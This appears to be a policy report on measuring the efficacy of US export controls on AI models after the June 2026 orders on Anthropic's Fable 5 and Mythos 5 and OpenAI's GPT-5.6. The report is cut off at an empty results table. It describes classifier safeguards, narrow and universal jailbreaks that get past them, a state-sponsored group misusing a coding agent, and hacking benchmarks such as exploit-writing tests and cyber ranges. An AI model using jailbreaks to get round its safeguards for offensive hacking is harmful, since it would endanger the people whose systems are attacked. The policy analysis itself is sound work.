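# Can the efficacy of export controls on AI models be measured?

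## Export controls on AI models and the two cases of June 2026

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before an item or a technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. The United States has used such rules on encryption software and computer chips. In June 2026 it used one for the first time to stop people from using particular AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. In the same month it asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit the release of a new model, GPT-5.6. The reported worry in both cases was that the models could help people break into computer systems. The efficacy of such a restriction is the reduction in harm it causes compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so it has to be estimated from other facts, and here those facts are in dispute. Anthropic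 and the government disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Much of what the public knows about who had access comes from anonymous sources. The government kept its order private and gave no reasons in it, and a good deal of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its product back on the market.

### Chips, weights and hosted access

A government can restrict who gets advanced AI by controlling the hardware, the model, or the use of the model. The hardware is the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI systems. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the system turns a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Most users have only hosted access, which means the weights stay on servers operated by the developer or a cloud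 company. Users send requests to those servers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another.

A developer can end access to a model it hosts within hours. This kind of control doesn't work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone with the hardware to run, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in releasing open-weight models.

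*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how US export controls expanded from chips to model weights. In October 2022, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. It later extended them to other places from which it thought the goods might be diverted. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which put weights under export control for the first time. The rule covered closed-weight models, those whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations. This threshold was based on the amount of computation used in training, not on the finished model's capabilities. The rule also sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access,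 countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restriction, and all others faced caps on the computing power they could import.

The diffusion rule never had much practical effect. In May 2025, before its main obligations began, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes what followed as a policy of non-enforcement, which stops just short of repeal. No other rule on model weights replaced it. Chip controls continued, and in November 2026 Commerce added restrictions on chip sales to overseas data centres, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale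 of AI chips abroad* (2026).

When the diffusion rule ended, the Commerce Department kept its underlying powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Thirteen months later, Commerce relied on those powers to control the use of a running model.

### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

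Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed mainly in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests or answers. At the launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the training of one model on the answers of a more capable one. When a classifier blocked a request or answer, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

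The security of the public product therefore depended on how hard it was to get around the classifiers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range. The distinction matters in the dispute because a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity would in effect turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5 for anyone who knew it, while a narrow one might yield only what a user could get elsewhere. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

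### The letter of 12 June

Three days after the release, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News saw a copy and reported on it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), published in News Times. Under the letter's terms, Anthropic would need an "individually-validated license" until further notice to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes.

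This was an is-informed letter, by which Commerce tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item, without making a general rule. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It does not publish them, and they often come before a public rule. Commerce can also send them quickly, without formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

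The letter also applied inside the United States, under a long-standing concept in export law called the deemed export. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country, on the reasoning that people take their knowledge with them when they leave. Giving a Canadian engineer in San Francisco access to controlled technology therefore counts as an export to Canada. The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company noted that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

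To comply, Anthropic would have had to sort its users by nationality, which is much harder than sorting them by location. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. This matters for measurement because the restriction that took effect was broader than the one Lutnick wrote, which would have left American users, including defenders of computer networks, with access to both models.

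The reasons for the letter emerged gradually, mostly from people other than its sender. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, and later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. The press also reported concern about a Mythos customer with ties to China. Just Security noted that some observers suspected a different motive, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government.

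Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. The company had a great deal at stake, since it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier and its latest valuation was above $900 billion.

### From shutdown to release, 12 June to 1 July

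Talks began almost at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. The first concession came on 26 June in a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) was the first to report. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list named more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 was still subject to export controls.

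The version without cybersecurity safeguards became available again before the version with them. This order fits a worry about who was using the model, because the government could check a list of a hundred institutions, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone and depended on its classifiers.

On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new BIS evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would end up with the wrong users. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. The company had also trained a new classifier to block the reported jailbreak. Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July.

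The licence requirement lasted 18 days. When it ended, Mythos 5 did not become a public product, and access to it remained restricted. An access restriction is any limit on who may use a model, whether the law imposes it, a government requests it or the company chooses it. Anthropic had restored the model to a set of American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring access for its other partners, at home and abroad.

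### Is the use of a hosted model an export?

Lawyers doubted from the start that Commerce had the power it claimed. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, found the letter novel in two ways. Commerce had treated the model itself as a controlled item, whereas earlier practice had focused on its weights or source code. It had also treated API access as an export, although the user and the server exchange only requests and answers.

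The government's own record complicates the second point. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a foreigner who uses software on a remote server, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, has not received an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, and the bill would be largely pointless if BIS already had that authority.

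The regulations Lutnick cited also match the letter only loosely. Section 744.22(b) deals with the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person in every country. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item, and the letter named no such item.

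The government has some basis for its case. The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding a risk. The firm also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was trying to control these models' offensive outputs rather than AI models in general. Working attack code is, after all, closer than a chatbot account to the technical information that export law has always covered.

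Four members of the House, two from each party, put the legal questions to Lutnick in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted, a question that bears directly on efficacy.

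Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case after access was restored, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, records in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on Legion's argument, and the legal question is still open.

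### The request to OpenAI

The second case rests on a different legal instrument, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the testing process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. Under the same section, none of this authorises a mandatory licence or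 preclearance.

None of it was ready when OpenAI finished GPT-5.6. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, but only as a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the group numbered around 20 companies, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but nothing as severe as government approval of each customer.

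CAISI then did further testing, with OpenAI's engineers on hand in Washington. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the company had the green light, and OpenAI confirmed a public launch for that Thursday. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July through ChatGPT, the API and other products, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

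The government made its request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 under a voluntary review process. The government published no export-control order for the model, and no licence requirement is known to have applied to it. OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It told Roytburg and Nolan (2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*) that it shared names of customers with the government and received feedback.

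It is unclear how free the company was to refuse. Two weeks earlier, it had seen the government force its closest competitor's best models off the market. In July, Kessler was asked what would make the next developer come forward, and he answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who now criticizes it, called the result an informal licensing regime without consistent rules.

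The two cases also leave different evidence. Anthropic's users had Fable 5 for three days, lost access, and later regained it. The public had no access to GPT-5.6 before its restriction, which delayed the public release by 13 days for Americans and foreigners alike.

### The position in early December 2026

No publicly known American export control on access to a named AI model is in force. *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the June directive as revoked on 30 June. Commerce does not publish is-informed letters, so one with less visible effects could exist without outsiders knowing. The public learned of the letter to Anthropic because the company had to explain why two of its products were no longer available.

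The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the text on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the framework which models the government considers dangerous enough to review, or what a developer must show.

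Anthropic has kept its two-product arrangement for later versions. In September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale at the same base price as Fable 5 and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

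## What a working control would achieve, and what must be measured

Commerce issued its order of 12 June on national security grounds, reportedly in response to a jailbreak. This doesn't establish what the order was meant to achieve, and nobody can tell whether a control worked without knowing its purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, part of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), doesn't narrow the possibilities much. It allows the government to control exports to keep items from people who would disrupt critical infrastructure, to preserve American military superiority, to strengthen the defence industrial base, and for several other purposes. The events of June 2026 suggest four more specific aims.

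### Four aims for one order

The most obvious aim of a control is to stop attackers from using Mythos 5, or a jailbroken Fable 5, to break into computer systems. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues against such controls, but accepts that a model of this class could give a hostile actor a real advantage against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its guardrails failed.

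A government may instead want to prevent a rival developer from distilling the model. According to press reports, this worry partly prompted the order. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Joseph Hoefer (2026), a government-relations strategist in Washington, notes that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. If distillation was the concern, the order's effect depends largely on how many answers the rival had already collected, because switching off a model does not recover them.

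Officials may also want to give defenders time. Defenders who get a powerful model a few weeks before everyone else can find and patch flaws first, so it matters less that attackers catch up later. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 and Lutnick's second letter, which restored Mythos 5 to selected American institutions, both fit this aim. His first letter fits it badly, since in practice it took the models away from both defenders and attackers. An investigator would measure success at this aim by counting the flaws that defenders patched during the head start.

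Or Commerce may have wanted to make Anthropic fix its safeguards. The company added a classifier against the reported jailbreak before it got its models back. To judge whether the order achieved this aim, we would need to know how much harder the jailbreak became and whether Anthropic would have made the same fix without an order.

Whether the 18-day shutdown succeeded therefore depends on what Commerce wanted. If it wanted to deny attackers the models, the control ended early, and an attacker willing to wait three weeks lost little. If it wanted a better classifier, the control ended because it had worked. The shutdown could have stopped all new distillation of the two models while leaving defenders worse off. An equally capable open-weight model would defeat an attempt to deny attackers access, but would hardly affect efforts to get a classifier fixed.

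Officials who never state their aim can later choose whichever aim best fits the facts. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, see a similar problem in earlier American policy. They argue that Washington never settled what it meant by the "weaponization" of AI, so regulators measured the computing power used in training because they could count it, and that measure gradually became the objective. When Commerce dropped the diffusion rule in 2025, it cited burdens on industry and diplomacy but did not address the misuse that the rule was meant to prevent. Later that year the administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China. In Gupta and Reddie's view, neither decision could be tested because there was no agreed measure of harm.

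### From an order to fewer harms

Denying attackers a capability is the aim closest to the reported worry about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the easiest to quantify. An order serves this aim only if it cuts off the people it targets, the loss of access leaves them less capable, and their reduced capability leads to fewer successful attacks.

Chip controls have often failed to deny access to the chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes reportedly widespread smuggling, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets for China. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, a case included in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. A hosted model is easier to cut off than a shipment of servers.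 In June 2026, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, so the denial of access must have been close to complete.

People who lose access to a controlled product may still keep the capability it gave them. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites BIS and an industry association as saying that after the United States set performance limits for chips, companies designed new ones that fell slightly below the limits and needed no licence. Chinese buyers could no longer get the controlled chips, but they could get chips that were nearly as good.

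The equivalent for a user of AI models is to switch to a substitute. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after Lutnick's letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply. But training such a model takes longer than a day, so the letter can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. The release shows that a substitute was available, but only capability tests can establish how good a substitute it was for an attacker.

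Finally, attackers with weaker tools may do just as much damage, because some break-ins don't require the best model. In the AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed, the attackers got in through familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

A restriction can also make attacks harder to detect. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that people who lose a hosted service move to models that they run themselves, where nobody can monitor them. Among other evidence, the paper cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Evidence about office workers may not apply to state hackers, but the mechanism is plausible. In 2025 Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group that was using the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic could not have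 detected this activity if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

### The arithmetic of denial

The steps of the chain multiply together, and the harm that defenders suffer comes off the total:

Harms prevented = attempts × share of targeted actors who lose access × (success rate with the restricted model − success rate with the best substitute) − harm from defenders' lost access

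The difference in brackets is the model's marginal capability, which is what the model lets a user do beyond what the best substitute allows. Here it is expressed as a rate of successful attacks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts while a control is in force, and that 20% of attempts succeed with the restricted model. Nobody has tested the substitute properly, so its success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The share of attackers who lose access is also unknown and could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If we ignore defenders, the control prevents at most 1,000 × 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 135 successful attacks. It prevents none if the substitute is as good as the restricted model, however many people it keeps out.

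Now suppose an investigator manages to pin down one of the two unknowns.

| What the investigator learns | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0 to 135 |
| The substitute succeeds 5% of the time | 15 to 135 |
| The substitute succeeds 20% of the time | 0 |
| The control denies access to 90% | 0 to 135 |
| The control denies access to 10% | 0 to 15 |

Proving that the control shut out 90% of attackers would take a lot of work and would not change the range. Learning that it shut out only 10% would lower the top of the range to 15. No finding about access can raise the bottom of the range above zero, because the substitute might be just as good. June 2026 resembled the row with 90% denial, because hardly anyone could use the two models. The argument was about what else an attacker could have used.

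Statisticians call the ends of such a range bounds, meaning the lowest and highest answers that fit everything known so far. Nothing in the example makes 67 more likely than 3 or 130, so the midpoint is not an estimate. Better evidence narrows the range, and an investigator can work out in advance which measurement would narrow it most. If the lower bound is zero, the evidence is consistent with a control that did nothing, and anyone who says it worked is assuming something about the substitute.

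Defenders' losses can push the lower bound below zero. Suppose, again with invented figures, that defenders without the model fail to stop between 0 and 40 attacks that they would have stopped with it. The full range is then −40 to 135. Even if the investigator knows that the substitute succeeds only 5% of the time, the range is −25 to 135, so the investigator cannot tell whether the control did more good than harm.

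The formula also uses averages, which mislead when the attackers a control stops differ from those it misses. Suppose skilled groups make 200 of the 1,000 attempts, and succeed 60% of the time with the restricted model and 15% with the substitute. Less skilled attackers make the other 800 attempts, and succeed 10% and 2.5% of the time. The overall rates are still 20% and 5%. A control that stops all the less skilled attackers and none of the skilled ones covers 80% of attempts, so by the formula it should prevent 120 successes. It prevents only 60, because the attackers it stops gained least from the model. This pattern is likely, since skilled and well-funded groups are also the best at getting round a restriction.

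Counting a delayed attack as prevented would also exaggerate the control's benefit. If an attacker waits 18 days for a model to return and then attacks, the control has only delayed the attack, unless defenders patched the flaw in the meantime. The number of successful attacks also doesn't measure harm, because a break-in at a hospital matters more than a defaced website.

### Two theories of when to control

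The formula is a way to judge a control after the fact, but a government has to decide beforehand, usually with poor information about the substitute. Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide. Under the incremental-risk approach, officials act only if a model would let an adversary do materially more than it could with what is already available elsewhere. Under the capability-based approach, a sensitive capability is enough reason to act, whether or not other models have it.

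The strongest argument for the incremental-risk approach is that a control on something available everywhere burdens American companies and their allies while denying a determined adversary very little. Anthropic made essentially this argument about Fable 5, and had a large commercial interest in winning it. According to Hoefer, a group of cybersecurity experts who urged the government to reverse course seems to have taken a similar view.

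The case for the capability-based approach is that, in Hoefer's words, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated." A government that restricts a harmless model can lift the restriction within weeks, as Lutnick did. A government that waits for proof that a model adds something new has no remedy if the capability spreads first. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker for hosted models. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch, it couldn't recall what users had already taken from it, such as knowledge of software flaws or answers for distillation, but nothing else remained out of its reach.

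An example using the same invented figures gives another reason to look at capability alone. Suppose two American companies each offer a model with which 20% of attacks succeed, while only 5% succeed with the next best model. Restricting just one of the two prevents nothing, because attackers move to the other. Restricting both, and shutting out 90% of attackers, prevents 135 successes. Officials who assessed each model's incremental risk separately would restrict neither and miss this benefit, even though each assessment was correct. The argument fails, however, if an equally capable model exists that the government cannot restrict.

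The broader approach is also easier to apply. An agency can find a sensitive capability by testing only the model under review, whereas judging incremental risk requires deep and current knowledge of what every other model in the world can do. Hoefer suspects that this will lead agencies to favour capability-based control whether or not it is the better policy. CAISI, the testing centre inside Commerce, already evaluates leading models before release, but when Hoefer wrote in June no published standard set out which findings would lead to which restrictions. The White House framework that followed in August has not publicly provided one.

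Whichever approach officials take, evaluating the result requires knowing how good the alternatives were, because the harm prevented depends on them. A capability-based order may still be a reasonable precaution when nobody knows how good the alternatives are.

### Foreign availability

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (Part 768 of the export regulations) lets a company argue that a control is ineffective because foreigners can get a substitute elsewhere. The company must show that an item of comparable quality is in fact available to the country in question from a source outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. For a country such as China, "ineffective" means that the control would not restrict the supply of items that make a significant contribution to the country's military potential.

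Part 768 also describes the evidence BIS will consider, including sales receipts, manuals, eyewitness depositions and comparisons by independent laboratories. A company that relies on what somebody told it should get a written statement from that person or, if it can't, supply a memorandum of the conversation. One piece of evidence is usually not enough for any of the four criteria, and BIS considers where the evidence came from and whether anything corroborates or contradicts it.

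If the Commerce Secretary finds foreign availability, Commerce normally drops the control or grants the licence. The President can override the finding on national security grounds for six months, which can be extended by up to twelve more. During that time the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the item to end its availability. If the talks fail, BIS removes the licence requirement. Part 768 thus combines an incremental-risk test with a capability-based exception that expires.

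An attacker's best substitute for a restricted model may not count as foreign-available. Anthropic said that other deployed models could already do what the jailbreak had got Fable 5 to do. If any of those models were American, an attacker could have used them, but they would not count as foreign availability. Excluding them makes sense if the US government can restrict every American model at once, but it makes less sense for an order that names one company.

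Other parts of the procedure also suit machines better than AI models. BIS judges comparable quality partly by the characteristics that the Commerce Control List gives for an item, but Commerce published no entry for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Quantity means little for an open-weight model because anyone can copy it, although running it takes hardware. Negotiations with a foreign government can stop sales of machine tools, but they cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Secretary has four months to decide on a company's submission, much longer than the 18 days that the control on Anthropic lasted.

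The regulation is outdated in other ways. It cites the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, and its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO members. But Congress kept the idea of assessing foreign availability. In the 2018 Act, it told Commerce to set up a process for assessing whether foreign items are comparable in quality to controlled ones. According to the policy statement in the U.S. Code, unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective". By law, when officials identify emerging technologies for control, they must also consider how well controls limit the spread of those technologies. If Commerce assessed foreign availability before it sent Anthropic the letter, it has not published the result.

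### What happened with encryption

Encryption is the one kind of software that Part 768 exempts. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list in November 1996, the terms stated that it "shall not be subject to any mandatory foreign availability review procedures". Exporters therefore lost the right to a formal ruling on whether foreigners could get equivalent encryption elsewhere.

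Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the United States restricted strong encryption to try to keep secure communications from its adversaries. Knowledge of the techniques spread through academic papers and open-source software, industry lobbied against the rules, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed, and that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy and share at almost no cost.

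That is hard to dispute as a description of the final outcome, but it doesn't settle how well the controls worked along the way. Some adversaries may have used weak encryption for years because strong products were hard to get, and intelligence agencies may have gained a lot from the delay. We can't tell from the eventual spread of a technology whether controlling it brought a large benefit in the meantime or none. The precedent also fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. Once researchers had published an encryption method, any competent programmer could implement it, whereas a user of Fable 5 never receives anything that could run without Anthropic's servers.

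Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to a hosted model, because the United States kept control of a service that others used. Until 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. If they are right, a control can improve the substitutes that later weaken it. An evaluation that measured the substitutes only on the day the control was ordered would miss this effect.

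Graylin and Rosenwasser make the same argument about AI. They note that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They suggest that American chip controls hastened this by pushing Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. But the low price could explain much of the growth even if export controls had no effect, and popularity on OpenRouter is weak evidence of how useful a model is to an attacker.

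### What auditors found at Commerce

Auditors have found little evidence from Commerce that its controls work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) examined the whole system for goods with both civilian and military uses, and found that BIS had not systematically evaluated whether the system protected American interests. BIS had not checked which licences led to exports, and it did not routinely analyse unlicensed exports, which made up most of the trade under its rules. It did measure how quickly it handled the first stages of a licence application.

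After the White House budget office noted in 2005 that BIS lacked measures of effectiveness, BIS planned to develop some with other agencies. Officials told GAO that the attempt failed for lack of cooperation and that they chose not to continue alone. One senior official said "it stands to reason" that the controls had limited access to American technology. That is probably true, but it doesn't show what those who lost access used instead. Commerce disputed GAO's findings but did not respond to its recommendations.

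The following January, GAO placed the government's programmes for protecting critical technologies, including export controls, on its list of high-risk areas. One reason was that there was no systematic way to tell whether the controls worked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. In January 2008, BIS adopted a new measure of effectiveness, the percentage of shipments that complied with its licensing rules, and GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented. Compliance could reach 100% even if every adversary had bought an equivalent product from someone else, because the measure only tracks whether exporters follow the rules. Commerce also told GAO that it had obtained data on how much American items contributed to key weapons systems, which is closer to a measure of effectiveness.

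Members of a Senate subcommittee asked GAO to study the effectiveness of the 2022 and 2023 chip controls, according to *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. GAO's December 2024 report to the subcommittee's leaders covers how Commerce wrote and carried out the rules and how companies coped with them. In a note on methods, the auditors wrote that they "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives".

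The 2018 Act requires Commerce to report every year on the effect of its controls on threats to national security. For the 2025 fiscal year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote one sentence on this, saying the controls had "a positive impact" by ensuring that sensitive items did not reach parties of concern. It then gave the average time for processing a licence, 62 days, which does not measure that effect. Elsewhere in the report, BIS cites the rise in penalties, from about $16 million the previous year to about $324 million in 2025, as a sign of how far enforcement has improved under the current administration. But penalties can also rise because violations get bigger. The $2.5 billion server case, which BIS counts among its successes, also suggests that many sensitive items may have reached parties of concern.

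The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published on 23 June while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, found that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. The audit examined whether BIS checked on goods after shipment within the required time and took the required steps against suspected violators. In May, the same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) reported that BIS needed to strengthen its checks on where goods end up to stop restricted shipments to Russia and Belarus. Both audits deal with whether controls keep goods from the people they target, but neither finding addresses what those people could use instead.

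The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), a bill two members introduced in April, would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to review every American chip control on China. For each control, the bureau would have to report the original purpose, the effect on Chinese military and AI capabilities, how far foreign alternatives had undermined it, and whether the bureau judges that it works. The public would get an unclassified version. The sponsors have partly prejudged the outcome, since the bill also has Congress declare that the controls have already affected China's military modernisation and AI development. The review would cover only chips, advanced computing and chipmaking equipment, so it would not include a control on access to a model like Fable 5.

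## Capability tests: could the restricted models do what others could not?

Capability tests provide the most direct evidence about a restricted model's marginal capability. A tester gives several models the same hacking task and counts how often each succeeds. In the 2026 tests, Mythos 5 was far better than the models publicly available in June at turning software flaws into working attacks. Its lead in finding the flaws was much less clear. By December, a Chinese open-weight model matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks.

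### How testers measure hacking ability

Breaking into a computer usually takes the skill to find a vulnerability (a flaw in the software) and then the skill to write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed). The worst result is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

Exploit-writing benchmarks test only the second skill. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all of which Chrome's developers have fixed. The model gets the faulty version and the fix, and has to build an attack. Automatic checks award up to 16 "flags" for progress, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to arbitrary code execution. A larger benchmark, ExploitGym, covers almost 900 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel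 and other programs, and gives credit only for code execution. Both resemble the work of an attacker who studies a published fix and targets people who haven't installed it.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. A third, Doing Life, resembles The Last Ones but has basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. AISI also sets capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model breaks into a single system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

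Finding unknown flaws is the hardest skill to test because testers have no list of correct answers. They can have a model search current software and then check the flaws it reports. This test comes closest to what an attacker would do, but the result depends on how long the model searches and how many flaws are left to find.

### What Mythos 5 could do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published at their launch, compares Mythos 5 with two older models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to selected organisations in April. Opus 4.8 was available to the public, including during the June shutdown. All three models were tested without cybersecurity safeguards.

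| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
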